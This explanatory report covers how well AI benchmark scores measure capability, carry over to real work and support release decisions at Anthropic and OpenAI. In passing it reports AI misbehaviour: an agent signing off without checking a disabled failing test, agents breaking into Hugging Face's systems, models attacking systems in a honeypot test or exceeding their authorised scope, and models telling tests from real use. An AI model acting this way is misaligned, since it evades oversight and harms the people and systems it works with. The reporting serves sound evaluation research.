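Language models show the same pattern. Kearns describes a 2024 study in which Ilić and Gignac found an average correlation of 0.73 between tests across 591 models, and a general factor, which they called "Artificial General Ability", that accounted for about 66% of the variance. Kearns disputes that interpretation because language models, unlike people, can differ in size by a factor of a thousand, and larger ones do better on most tests. The general factor might therefore be a proxy for size.

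To test this, Kearns used results for 4,395 open models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard. An ordinary factor analysis found one factor that accounted for 72% of the variance the tasks shared. This factor correlated with the number of parameters, the adjustable values in a model (R² = 0.474). Kearns then fitted a "structured capabilities" model, in which an AI model's size influences several underlying capabilities, and these influence its scores, along with errors specific to each task. This second analysis also adjusted the scores for guessing and converted them to log-odds. It found three factors instead of one dominant one, and they accounted for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variance.

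Kearns concludes that the general factor is an illusory proxy for scale, but evidence in the thesis suggests that this is too strong. Converting the scores to log-odds without accounting for model size gave almost the same split (41%, 37% and 14%). The dominant factor therefore seems to have broken up mainly because of the log-odds conversion, not because the analysis accounted for size. All three new factors still tracked model size.

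A more direct check in the thesis removed the effect of model size from each task's scores before comparing them. The average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48, and the strength of the largest common dimension fell by about a fifth. Size therefore explains part of the correlation, but much of it remains. Some of the remainder may come from differences that parameter counts don't capture, such as the amount and quality of training data.

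Kearns also estimated capabilities from 18 tasks and used them to forecast performance on the nineteenth. The new model had a lower average error than a rival method based on principal components (1.16 against 1.47), but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.64). The new model did better on 12 of the 19 tasks. These results don't show that separating size from capability improves forecasts, though the separation is still reasonable in principle, since a parameter count is a design choice and not a skill.

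### One factor or several at the frontier

*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) tests whether four "economic" benchmarks, which imitate paid professional work or tasks done with tools, measure anything that academic tests miss. It uses a July 2026 snapshot of the Artificial Analysis leaderboard, and its main analyses cover the 96 model configurations with scores on all twelve benchmarks. Zhu fixed the hypotheses and pass marks in advance, and used release dates in place of parameter counts, which leading developers rarely publish.

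Every pair of the twelve benchmarks correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.79. When Zhu extracted three factors, the first accounted for 74.5% of the shared variance. A standard test keeps only the factors that are stronger than those random data of the same size would produce, and only the first factor passed.

The first factor also tracked release date (R² = 0.505). After Zhu removed the date trend from every benchmark, the factor's share fell by 14.9 points to 59.6%. The plan had required a drop of at least 15 points, so Zhu reported the test as failed. The interval for the drop ran from −5.3 to 32.7 points, so release date could have a large effect on the factor's share or none. Even after the adjustment, the economic benchmarks did not form a separate factor under the planned rule.

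Zhu then hid one economic benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other eleven. A simple average explained 77% of the variance in the hidden benchmark, and three factors explained 81% (the 95% interval for the improvement was 1.9 to 5.5 percentage points). Three factors also predicted the eight non-economic benchmarks better on average, so the extra information was not specifically economic.

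Using several factors improved the results only with linear methods. Methods based on decision trees, which can fit more irregular relationships, did better with the single average. The tree methods made larger errors overall on the economic benchmarks, which is a reason to give the linear results more weight. Still, the advantage of several factors depends on the choice of method. No rule for choosing the number of factors led to three, though the linear result also held with two, four or five.

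Zhu argues that these results are compatible because a second dimension can be too weak to count as a factor by a strict rule and still slightly improve prediction. The prediction test also left the other economic benchmarks in place when it hid one. Hiding all four at once would have been a better test of whether economic tasks add information that non-economic benchmarks don't provide.

### What the correlations support

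Because of the general factor, a single index is quite informative about models' relative standing. A model's average on eleven of Zhu's benchmarks predicted its result on the twelfth with a typical error of 0.47 standard deviations, or about five points on a benchmark where models' scores have a standard deviation of ten. This is accurate enough to tell a weak model from a strong one, but not to choose between two leading models that are three points apart, where the specific benchmark matters.

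The correlations are much weaker evidence about what a test measures. Suppose mathematics and translation were independent skills, but developers improved both every year, so that release date accounted for 70% of the variation in each. The two scores would correlate at 0.7 across models of all ages, but not at all among models released in the same month. Similarly, schoolchildren's reading and arithmetic both improve with age, so a general factor found among children aged 6 to 16 would mostly reflect age and wouldn't show that the two are one skill.

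The general factor still reflects real progress, since newer models have improved on many tests, just as older children are better at both subjects. Removing the date trend also removes some of that progress, as Zhu acknowledges. Whether to remove it depends on the question. A study of progress over several years needs the trend, but a buyer choosing among this month's models should look at the differences between models of the same age.

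A strong general factor also does not mean that any one model is about equally good at every subject. Qwen3.8-27B, for instance, did far better in medicine than in law on Taiwan's national examinations. If every model scored exactly 50 points lower in law than in medicine, the correlation between the two subjects would be 1, because correlation does not depend on the difference between their averages. The models would rank in the same order in both subjects, but all of them would do poorly in law.

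Correlations between benchmark scores across existing models may also not hold for a model with unusual training. A developer could train a model intensively on mathematics and raise its mathematics score without improving its other skills. An index built on past correlations would then overestimate those skills.

Zhu proposes that anyone launching a benchmark check both whether it forms a factor of its own and whether several factors predict its scores better than a single average does. These checks would help identify benchmarks that merely repeat the general trend. But they could wrongly count against a benchmark that measures something new, since no combination of existing benchmarks can predict a skill that none of them covers. Zhu accepts that such a benchmark needs evidence from outside the leaderboard.

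### Starting from a theory of capability

Factor analysis infers capabilities from scores. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, argue that evaluators should instead define capability before they calculate a score. Every score already depends on some theory of what capability is. Taking a plain average, for example, means treating capability as the expected share of correct answers and all items as equally informative.

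Item response theory replaces the share of questions answered correctly with an estimated ability. Cognitive diagnostic models instead divide capability into skills. For example, a model needs both addition and subtraction to work out 3 + 4 − 1. Under an "and" rule, a model that has every required skill succeeds except for occasional slips, and any other model succeeds only by guessing. With a 10% slip rate and a 20% guess rate, a model with both skills gets 90% of such questions right. A model that can add but not subtract gets 20%, the same as a model that can do neither. An "or" rule suits problems that can be solved in several ways, where any one of the skills is enough. Another approach arranges the skills in a network, so that some depend on others.

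Jo and Wilson applied these theories to seven open models on eight tasks, with several phrasings of each question. Ranking the models by average score and by item response theory gave mostly the same order. However, one Qwen model had the same accuracy on a word-category task and a sarcasm task, but its estimated ability under item response theory was higher on the word-category task because those questions were harder.

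The diagnostic model and the network differed more in their estimates of social reasoning. In the diagnostic model, only weak social reasoning could account for a tested model's poor results on film recommendations. The network also included world knowledge, and weakness there could account for some of the poor results, so its estimates of social reasoning were markedly higher. Both analyses used the same answers, so the scores alone cannot show which estimate is right.

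Jo and Wilson propose an "Evaluation Card" to make such choices visible. An evaluator would state on the card what a higher score means, what skills the tasks involve, and which sources of variation, such as phrasing, the evaluation averages over or holds fixed. The evaluator would also check whether the conclusions hold under other plausible theories.

Jo and Wilson consider two objections. The first is that benchmarks are engineering tools, which need to be quick and simple more than theoretically sound. This is convincing for routine checks during development, and Jo and Wilson accept such uses. They reply that people often reuse the same scores for public claims, where unstated assumptions can mislead. The second objection is that a benchmark should predict real outcomes, whether or not anyone can interpret its score. They agree that outcomes matter most in the end, but argue that an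 explicit theory helps clarify what the score predicts.

A richer theory also gives the analyst more choices, so a developer could pick the skill map that makes its model look best. Disclosing the map on a card wouldn't prevent this. Requiring the theory to predict results that the analyst hadn't seen would be a stronger safeguard, particularly if the analyst had to choose the theory before running the test.

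To fill in the card for BBQ, the developer would have to decide what to measure. If "less biased" means giving stereotyped answers no more often than the opposite ones, the developer should report the direction of the model's mistakes. If the aim is to measure how well a model identifies questions that have no answer, accuracy is the right score, but the developer shouldn't publish it under the heading "bias".

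## Do benchmark scores predict performance in real use?

Even if a benchmark measures the ability to fix bugs, a model that scores 80% on it won't necessarily fix 80% of the bugs in a company's own software. Whether the score carries over depends on the benchmark's external validity.

### How real work differs from a test

Benchmarks cover some kinds of work far more thoroughly than others. *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that 39.7% of benchmarking effort goes into topics such as mathematics and coding, although the related occupations make up only 3.5% of US jobs. Most employers therefore have to extrapolate from tests of work that few of their staff do.

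Test questions are also clearer than many requests at work. When Wan and colleagues generated questions covering the whole range of US jobs, they had a language model check that each question contained everything needed to answer it. Without this check, a wrong answer might be due to missing information in the question. But customers and managers leave things out, and a benchmark of complete questions doesn't test whether an assistant notices the gap and asks about it.

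Mistakes are more likely to accumulate in long jobs. If an agent gets each of 20 steps right 98% of the time and never notices a mistake, it will finish about 67% of jobs without an error. METR's time horizons relate success to task length, but mostly for software tasks that an agent does alone.

Working with other people adds further problems. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) describes an evaluation in which agents work with scripted colleagues. In one case, a colleague had disabled a failing software test and told the agent it didn't need to review anything. The open model gpt-oss-120b read a log that showed one failure, then the colleague's change, then a run with no failures. It never opened the changed file and told the team that it saw no issues and planned to merge the code into the next release. To pass, it had to warn the release managers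 that the disabled test had been failing because of a real bug.

### Code that passes the tests but fails review

Most coding benchmarks accept any solution that passes hidden tests. Software maintainers also care whether new code is readable, documented and consistent with the rest of the project.

In METR's *Research Update* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real issues from two large open-source projects and passed the original developers' tests 38% of the time (95% confidence interval: ±19 points). METR staff reviewed 15 of the attempts by hand and found none that a project could merge without substantial extra work. Of the four that had passed the tests, all lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and one didn't do its main job correctly. METR estimated that fixing these four would take an average of 26 minutes each, about a third of the time the original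 developers had needed for a whole task. The sample is tiny, so although none of the four was acceptable, the true rate of acceptable solutions among those that pass the tests could be as high as 53%, at 95% confidence.

In a larger study by METR (2026), four maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. Most of the pull requests had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers decided whether they would merge each one, and METR didn't tell them who or what had written it.

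Maintainers' decisions are partly subjective, so METR also gave them 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. METR divided each model's acceptance rate by that figure, so a raw rate of 34% would become an adjusted score of 50%.

The models scored 34.9 points lower with the maintainers than with the automatic tests, or 24.2 points lower (standard error 2.7) after the adjustment. These gaps imply that about 58% of the models' attempts passed the tests and that maintainers would have merged about 23%, or 33% after the adjustment.

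The maintainers rejected changes for poor code quality, for breaking other parts of the project, or for not solving the problem at all. They accepted changes from Claude Opus 4 barely more often than those from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but more of Opus 4's failures were due only to code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mainly on code quality, where GPT-5 was substantially weaker than Anthropic's models.

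The study is good evidence that a gap exists, but its size is less certain than the standard error suggests. METR treats the 68% baseline as exact, although the Wilson interval for 32 acceptances out of 47 runs from 54% to 80%. The gap would be about 15 points with a 54% baseline and 29 points with an 80% baseline. The gap also varied by project, from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest. A single maintainer reviewed all the pytest changes, so part of that difference may come from one strict reviewer.

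METR also assumed that maintainers would reject any change that failed the tests. In a small check, maintainers would have accepted a failed change on only 1 of 27 issues. But OpenAI's audit of the same benchmark found many tests that reject correct solutions, so the true gap may be smaller.

METR doesn't claim to have found a limit on what the models can do. Each model had one attempt and no feedback, while human developers usually revise their code after a review. Better instructions might also fix many of the quality problems. There is little evidence that the gap between maintainers' scores and test scores is growing. Maintainers' scores rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores (standard error 5.5). Among models that led the field at release, the difference was 4.1 points a year (standard error 12.1).

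Benchmark builders can include some of these standards in the test itself. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* describes 150 tasks in which a solution passes only if it has no fault serious enough for a maintainer to reject it. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, maintainers wrote the grading criteria, which cover style and project conventions as well as correct behaviour. Cognition, which sells a coding agent, claims that its benchmark accepts 81% fewer bad solutions than SWE-bench Pro. An outside body should check this figure.

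### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

An average success rate doesn't show how well an AI agent suits coding or customer service. A programmer who dislikes the agent's first attempt can ask for another, but a customer-service agent that issues refunds on its own may get only one chance at each request, and it will handle the same kinds of request repeatedly.

Suppose two agents each succeed on 90% of attempts. An erratic agent has a 90% chance of success on every task. A predictable agent always succeeds on nine tasks out of ten and never on the tenth. Two of the scoring rules described earlier separate them. Pass@k counts a task as solved if at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k only if all k succeed. If p is an agent's chance of success on a given task, then

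pass@k = average over tasks of 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

pass^k = average over tasks of pᵏ

| | Erratic agent | Predictable agent |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 90% | 90% |
| At least one success in eight (pass@8) | almost 100% | 90% |
| Eight successes in eight (pass^8) | 43% | 90% |

Which agent is better depends on whether someone can check the results. If mistakes are easy to spot, the user can try again, and the erratic agent will eventually complete almost everything. If nobody checks, the predictable agent is better, as long as the company can find out which tasks it fails and give those to people.

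Both measures apply to repeated attempts at the same task. If each agent instead did eight different tasks chosen at random, each would have a 43% chance of getting all eight right.

An unbiased estimate of pass^k is the share of all possible groups of k recorded attempts in which every attempt succeeded. If an agent succeeds in 9 of 10 attempts at a task, 9 of the 45 possible groups of eight contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^8 is 20%. Raising 0.9 to the eighth power instead gives 43%, but estimates made this way are too high on average. The result for one task is very noisy, so the evaluator averages it over many tasks.

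### Are more accurate agents more reliable?

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents have become more dependable as they have become more accurate. The study covered 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The models attempted the 165 GAIA tasks and 26 customer-service tasks from tau-bench. The study excluded 24 other tau-bench tasks in which an earlier audit had found errors.

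Each model attempted every task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions, changed data formats, made tools fail at random and asked the agents how confident they were in their work. They calculated twelve metrics in four groups:

| Group | What the metrics measure |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, follow similar steps and cost about the same |
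| Robustness | How much accuracy survives tool failures, format changes and rewording |
| Predictability | Whether the agent's stated confidence matches its success |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how serious the violations are |

For outcomes, the consistency score is the average over tasks of (2p − 1)², where p is the agent's success rate on a task. The erratic agent would score 0.64 and the predictable agent 1. An agent that failed every task every time would also score 1, because the metric measures only repeatability. Estimating p from five runs makes agents look somewhat more consistent than they are. An agent with a 50% chance of success on every task should score 0, but with five runs it would average 0.2.

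The overall reliability score averages consistency, robustness and predictability. Rabanser and colleagues left safety out because an average could hide rare but disastrous failures.

Over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose much faster than overall reliability, which improved moderately on the customer-service tasks and barely on GAIA. Agents that could solve a task often failed when they tried it again. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to approach a task. Many models handled tool failures well but did worse when the researchers reworded an instruction.

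Recent models did break fewer rules, and they were better calibrated, meaning their confidence matched their success rate more closely. But users can't tell from calibration alone which results to check. An agent that reports 80% confidence on every task and succeeds on 80% of them is perfectly calibrated, yet its confidence is the same whether it succeeds or fails. Models' ability to distinguish their successes from their failures generally improved on the customer-service tasks but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models got worse.

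Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) presents earlier results from the same researchers, covering 14 models and more than 500 benchmark runs, which also showed only marginal gains in reliability. The researchers ask NIST to recommend repeated runs, tests under changed conditions and separate scores for each kind of reliability. They also recommend that evaluators state whether a person will check the system's work, since 90% accuracy may be enough for an assistant but not for an agent that acts alone.

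Reliability remains a separate concern even when a model is very capable, although high accuracy limits how inconsistent its outcomes can be. An agent that succeeds on 70% of attempts can have a consistency score anywhere from 0.16 to 1, but at 99% the score can't fall below 0.96. High accuracy under one set of conditions still doesn't guarantee that an agent will cope with rewording or recognise its own mistakes.

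The GAIA result is compatible with the finding by Luettgau and colleagues that most GAIA tasks either always succeeded or always failed. If six tasks in ten always had the same outcome and the other four each succeeded half the time, the consistency score would be only 0.6.

The study covers only two benchmarks, each with one harness, so other agents and tasks may give different results. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) warns that even the ranking of agents can change with the sample of tasks, the mix of difficulty levels and the judge.

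### Evidence that scores do carry over

METR's 2025 study also contains evidence in favour of benchmarks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% time horizon of about an hour on METR's benchmark tasks. The real issues averaged 1.3 hours, and the slope of 0.6 used earlier for these curves gives an expected success rate of 44% on tasks of that length. The model passed the tests on 38% of the real issues, well within the margin of error. The benchmark therefore predicted the test results on real issues quite well, but not whether a project could use the code.

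Wan and colleagues found that cheap tests can predict the results of more realistic ones. They wrote questions for 43 occupations and compared ten models' scores on them with the same models' scores on GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark built from tasks that professionals supplied. The average rank correlation was 0.67. The new questions cost less than $1,000 to produce, compared with an estimated $500,000 or more for GDPval's. But with only ten models, a correlation of 0.67 for a single occupation has a 95% interval of roughly 0.07 to 0.91. GDPval is also a benchmark, so predicting its scores doesn't establish that a test predicts performance in real use. The same limit applies to Zhu's finding that an average of other tests predicts economic benchmarks well.

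Roig (2025), in *Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark*, reports the opposite for office tasks such as processing spreadsheets and querying databases. Traditional rankings predicted the results poorly, and newer Qwen and Llama models didn't always beat their predecessors. This evidence is also limited, because Roig works for an AI vendor and tested mostly open models, and the 570 items in each run came from only 19 templates.

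There is less evidence about people at work. In early 2025, METR asked experienced open-source developers to list tasks they planned to do, then randomly chose which ones they could use AI on. According to METR (2026), tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI (95% interval 2% to 39%). Leading models could then solve 40% to 52% of SWE-bench Verified issues on their own, so many people would have expected AI to save time.

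METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. For ten of the original developers, tasks took 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more). For 47 new developers, tasks took 4% less time (interval from 15% less to 9% more). Neither result clearly shows a speed-up. There is better evidence that the original developers' results changed between the two trials, because their two estimates are about 2.4 standard errors apart if we treat them as independent. That change fits the rise in benchmark scores over the same period, though the developers had also had more time to learn the tools.

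Newer models also appear to be doing larger pieces of work. Epoch AI examined 7,524 changes merged into the public code of OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, between April 2025 and June 2026. On a small but growing share of working days, a single contributor did work that would have taken an experienced developer more than 24 hours without AI. However, AI models estimated these times, and contributors to Codex are not typical programmers. The growth could also come from people running more agents at once.

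Some measures of practical success have fallen. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that projects had become more likely to merge agents' work on some tasks, such as user interfaces, and less likely on others. The declines don't necessarily mean that the agents have got worse, because reviewers may have become stricter.

A much higher score is reasonable evidence that a model will be more useful, but it doesn't show how much more. The benefit also depends on whether people use the model. Wan and colleagues had a language model play the part of workers and estimate how much time AI could save on each of their tasks. Among tasks where the estimate was at least 25%, 79% had little or no recorded use of Anthropic's Claude. Benchmark scores also don't reflect obstacles such as privacy rules and proprietary systems that a chatbot can't access, which were among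 the obstacles in tasks where the estimated savings were small.

### What a direct validation study would need

To test directly whether a benchmark predicts performance in real use, researchers would draw tasks at random from the kind of work being studied, including the vague and tedious ones. They would assign the tasks at random to several models, each with the tools that real users have. Reviewers who didn't know which model had done the work would judge it alongside work done by people. The researchers would also record how long it took to fix the work, how serious the failures were and whether the model succeeded again on a second attempt.

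Some developers refused to take part in METR's second trial because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks for the same reason. METR therefore believes its results understate the benefit of AI. A study of benchmark scores could avoid much of this problem by giving everyone AI and varying only the model. It would show whether models with higher scores produce better results, though it wouldn't measure the total benefit of AI. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) takes a similar approach, estimating how the speed and quality of professionals' work change with the capability of the model they use.

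To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in acceptance from 60% to 65%, the study would need about 1,470 independent tasks for each model. It would also need many models, because each model adds only one data point to the correlation between scores and outcomes. Even with 30 models instead of ten, the confidence interval around a correlation of 0.67 would run from about 0.41 to 0.83.

The researchers should publish their predictions before collecting the results and compare them with predictions based only on the models' release dates. If the dates predict just as well, the benchmark adds nothing to the prediction. By the end of the study, developers would probably have replaced most of the models in it. The relationship between score and outcome could still help in judging their successors, but researchers would have to keep checking it, since developers may start training models for that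 benchmark.

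## How do developers and regulators treat test results as assurance?

Developers release models without waiting for a study like that. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5 in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5.1 at the start of September and Claude Opus 5.5 three weeks later. Each time, it had to decide whether the model was safe enough based on the tests it could run before the launch.

Leading developers follow written policies when deciding whether to release a model, and their steps are roughly the same. The developer names a risk, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon, and sets a threshold by describing the capability that would make the risk serious. It then chooses tests related to that capability, compares the results with the threshold and asks experts to interpret them. Finally, it releases the model, restricts who can use it, or holds it back.

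Thresholds for severe risks are often descriptions of capabilities rather than test scores. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that under the Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for such risks, a model counts as Critical in cybersecurity if it can find previously unknown flaws in many well-defended, critical real-world systems and build working attacks on them without human help. It also qualifies if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal. No benchmark score is equivalent to either description, so someone has to judge how far a set of scores supports the conclusion that a model meets it.

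### Ruling a danger out and showing that it exists

Some screening tests are much easier than the dangerous task. A model that can't answer textbook questions about viruses probably can't guide anyone through making one, so failing such a test helps rule out the danger. Passing is much weaker evidence that a model is dangerous, because many harmless models know textbook virology.

Other tests are demonstrations, which require the model to do the dangerous task itself or something close to it. If a model breaks into a well-defended browser, the test shows that it can do so, but a failure may only mean that the testers elicited its abilities poorly.

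Bayes' rule gives the amount by which each result should change an evaluator's mind:

odds after the test = odds before × P(result if capable) / P(result if not capable)

Suppose experts put the chance that a new model has a dangerous capability at 20% before testing. The pass rates in this table are invented:

| Test | Pass rate if capable | Pass rate if not | Chance of capability after a pass | Chance after a failure |
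|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screening test | 95% | 40% | 37% | 2% |
| Demonstration | 50% | 1% | 93% | 11% |
| Screening test that has become too easy | 99% | 97% | 20% | 8% |

In the last row, almost every model passes, so a pass leaves the chance unchanged. Anthropic reached this point with its tests of autonomous AI research. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6* reports that the company could no longer use them to rule out the next danger level in its policy and relied on a survey of its employees instead. When Opus 5 came out in July, Mowshowitz complained in *Claude Opus 5* that the tests were still saturated and that he saw no sign of a fix. He had nevertheless agreed with the decision to release Opus 4.6, and considered every other developer's process worse.

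### Scores and judgement in the Opus 5.5 system card

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 applies these steps to several risks. In Anthropic's terms, a model with CB-1 capabilities can help with known chemical or biological weapons, and one with CB-2 capabilities can help with new ones. The main conclusions in the executive summary combine scores and judgement:

| Conclusion | Contribution of scores | Contribution of judgement |
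|---|---|---|
| CB-1 but not CB-2 | Results differ only modestly from those of Mythos 5.1 | Deciding which weaknesses disqualify a model from CB-2 |
| AI research ability below the threshold | Capability at or slightly above that of Mythos 5.1, plus internal measures of the pace of development | Deciding how much of any speed-up AI has caused, and whether it will last |
| No sign of novel offensive cyber capabilities | Equal to or better than Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 on every cyber test in the card | Deciding that better results still don't amount to a new kind of capability |
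| Low risk of catastrophe from misalignment | Tests of the model's behaviour | A long argument in a separate risk report |

Anthropic's conclusion that Opus 5.5 fell short of CB-2 relies heavily on comparison with an earlier model, Mythos 5.1. Anthropic had already judged, with some uncertainty, that Mythos 5.1 fell short of CB-2 (*System Card*, 2026), and it reached the same verdict on Opus 5.5 because the model was similar and had several of the same weaknesses.

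This is a sensible way to reuse expensive expert work, but small differences can add up. Suppose each of five new models scores three points more than its predecessor, and each comparison has a four-point margin of error. No single comparison would show a clear improvement, although the fifth model would score 15 points more than the one the experts examined. Also comparing each new model with that original would reveal the trend.

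Anthropic mostly expresses the uncertainty in words. It describes a small drop in election-integrity scores as within the margin of error, which is a statistical statement. The CB-2 verdict has no equivalent margin because it depends on whether certain weaknesses would stop the model from substituting for scarce human experts, and more test items wouldn't settle that question.

The misalignment rating is even less like a score. In July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 described the alignment risk of Fable 5, then the company's most capable generally available model, as "very low". By September, Anthropic had raised the rating to "low" because of incidents outside its planned tests. The two labels don't show how much Anthropic's estimate of the risk rose.

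### Has AI doubled the pace of AI research?

Anthropic's threshold for AI research is closer to a number, since it concerns AI doubling the pace at which models improve. In the Opus 5.5 card, the company reports that its internal measures did not show a sustained doubling caused by AI, and that external testing was consistent with this. METR (2026), one of the external evaluators, tested the model on five tasks over ten business days and cautions that it did not set out to verify compliance with any of Anthropic's thresholds. Its results could therefore be consistent with Anthropic's conclusion without certifying it.

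A much deeper investigation followed in November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which drew on internal data and staff interviews. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's main estimate, that since October 2025 Anthropic's models had improved on the company's own benchmark index 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8).

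That interval can't show whether the true figure is above or below 2. Treating it as a rough probability distribution gives about a 40% chance that the pace had at least doubled. METR was less sure than the interval suggests. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR as saying it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3. The threshold also counts only the speed-up that AI caused, and METR attributes most but not all of the total speed-up to AI. If AI's share were 70% on a multiplicative scale, AI alone would have raised the pace by a factor of 1.9^0.7, or about 1.6.

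Informed readers of this evidence still disagreed with Anthropic. According to Mowshowitz, Ajeya Cotra of METR concluded that the company had already crossed the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) says it is plausible that models from July had crossed it, but agrees that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low.

Anthropic then published two assessments in two days. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic assessed Claude Mythos 5.2 as below the threshold in the model's system card, dated 9 November, "though this assessment is uncertain". On 10 November, the company announced in an amended prospectus for investors that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models. Zinner points out that both can be true, because the card is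 about one model and the prospectus is about the direction of the company's research. The second assessment is a forecast, so no existing model's score could have confirmed or refuted it.

### OpenAI's decisions about Astra

OpenAI classified GPT-6 Astra in two stages. On 7 August 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical capabilities based on test results and expert assessments. It was also dealing with the aftermath of a security test in which other OpenAI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives both developments as reasons to strengthen OpenAI's safeguards. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and delayed parts of Astra's development and release.

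On 1 September, OpenAI concluded that Astra had the capability, which it had previously been unable to rule out. The model had scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. Because of concerns about contamination, OpenAI built another test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, a browser component. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unreported flaws. In expert-led assessments, it also produced working attacks on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system.

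Twenty items are too few for a precise score, but precision hardly matters here, because one working attack on a hardened browser proves that the model can produce such an attack at least sometimes. OpenAI's definition also requires that the model be able to attack *many* critical systems, which the company had to infer from a few targets. That judgement was cautious, since a Critical classification brings stricter safeguards.

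To release Astra, OpenAI also had to conclude that its safeguards would "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". In tests that tried to trick the models into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made 20 would have an 83% chance of getting past Astra's refusals at least once. The release decision therefore also depended on other protections, including classifiers that look for misuse, monitoring, and limits on who could use the most advanced capabilities. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI warned the safeguards might interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security.

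OpenAI separately tested whether Astra would misbehave on its own. In this version of the honeypot test, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56% of cases and Astra in none, although a clean test result doesn't rule out rare failures in use. OpenAI released Astra with restrictions despite its Critical capabilities. In late September, however, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, after it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

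### What official guidance covers

Official guidance covers how to run a test more fully than how to decide what result is good enough. Developers can follow the EU's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. According to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, Appendix 3 of the code's Safety and Security chapter requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility.

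Internal validity means that a result is correct for the test as run, so wrong answer keys and leaked questions undermine it. External validity means that the result holds beyond the test, and METR's study of code review showed how a coding test can fall short of this. A result is reproducible if someone else can repeat the test and get much the same result. An evaluation could meet all three requirements and still leave open whether, say, a 5% rate of unsafe answers is acceptable.

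Reproducibility also conflicts with the secrecy that protects a test from leaks. Outsiders can't repeat OpenAI's test, which uses 20 recent flaws, unless the company shares it. For the public version of the November assessment, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. An independent body could repeat such work confidentially, as in sequestered testing.

NIST AI 800-2 sets out voluntary practices for automated benchmarks, from choosing a test to analysing and reporting the results, while NIST AI 800-3 covers the statistical models. NIST published AI 800-2 as an initial public draft in January 2026 and accepted comments until 31 March. The International Network's guidance, published in July, still cites the draft. NIST acknowledges that automated benchmarks can't meet every evaluation objective and plans guidelines for other kinds of test.

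The International Network's guidance deliberately covers only how to choose and run existing automated tests, most of which measure capability. It excludes propensity tests, attempts to defeat safeguards, expert assessments of capability, and the interpretation of results. Anthropic and OpenAI made their hardest judgements about Opus 5.5 and Astra in these areas. An evaluator could follow the guidance fully and still have no official help in deciding whether to release a model.

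### Why institutions rely on tests, and why critics object

Regulators and developers have good reasons to use tests despite these gaps. Anyone with the same items and harness can repeat a test on a new model and compare the results. The International Network values automated tests for their scale and consistency, and suggests using them as a baseline or for screening, alongside periodic human review. NIST considers them particularly useful for organisations that are short of time, expertise or resources. Without tests, a customer or regulator might have only the developer's claims to rely on. The Astra case also shows that a threshold written in advance can constrain a company, since OpenAI delayed its own flagship model.

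Branford and Kraft (2026), in *The Benchmark Trap*, object that benchmarks turn a limited technical performance into public evidence of something much broader, such as "reasoning" or "safety". The launch of Opus 5.5 shows how this can happen. In *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), Anthropic highlights the best results of any model so far on an automated alignment audit covering thousands of simulated scenarios. In the system card, Anthropic also reports that when it tested the models as agents, without the additional safeguards it uses in production, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models compared. The two results are compatible because the tests measure different behaviour, and Anthropic does mention on the launch page that its alignment testing has limits. But a customer who remembers only the audit might expect the model to be safer in every respect.

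The International AI Safety Report 2026, an assessment by a large international group of experts, describes a wider "evaluation gap", meaning that performance in tests before release does not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be once people are using it. It also warns that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use.

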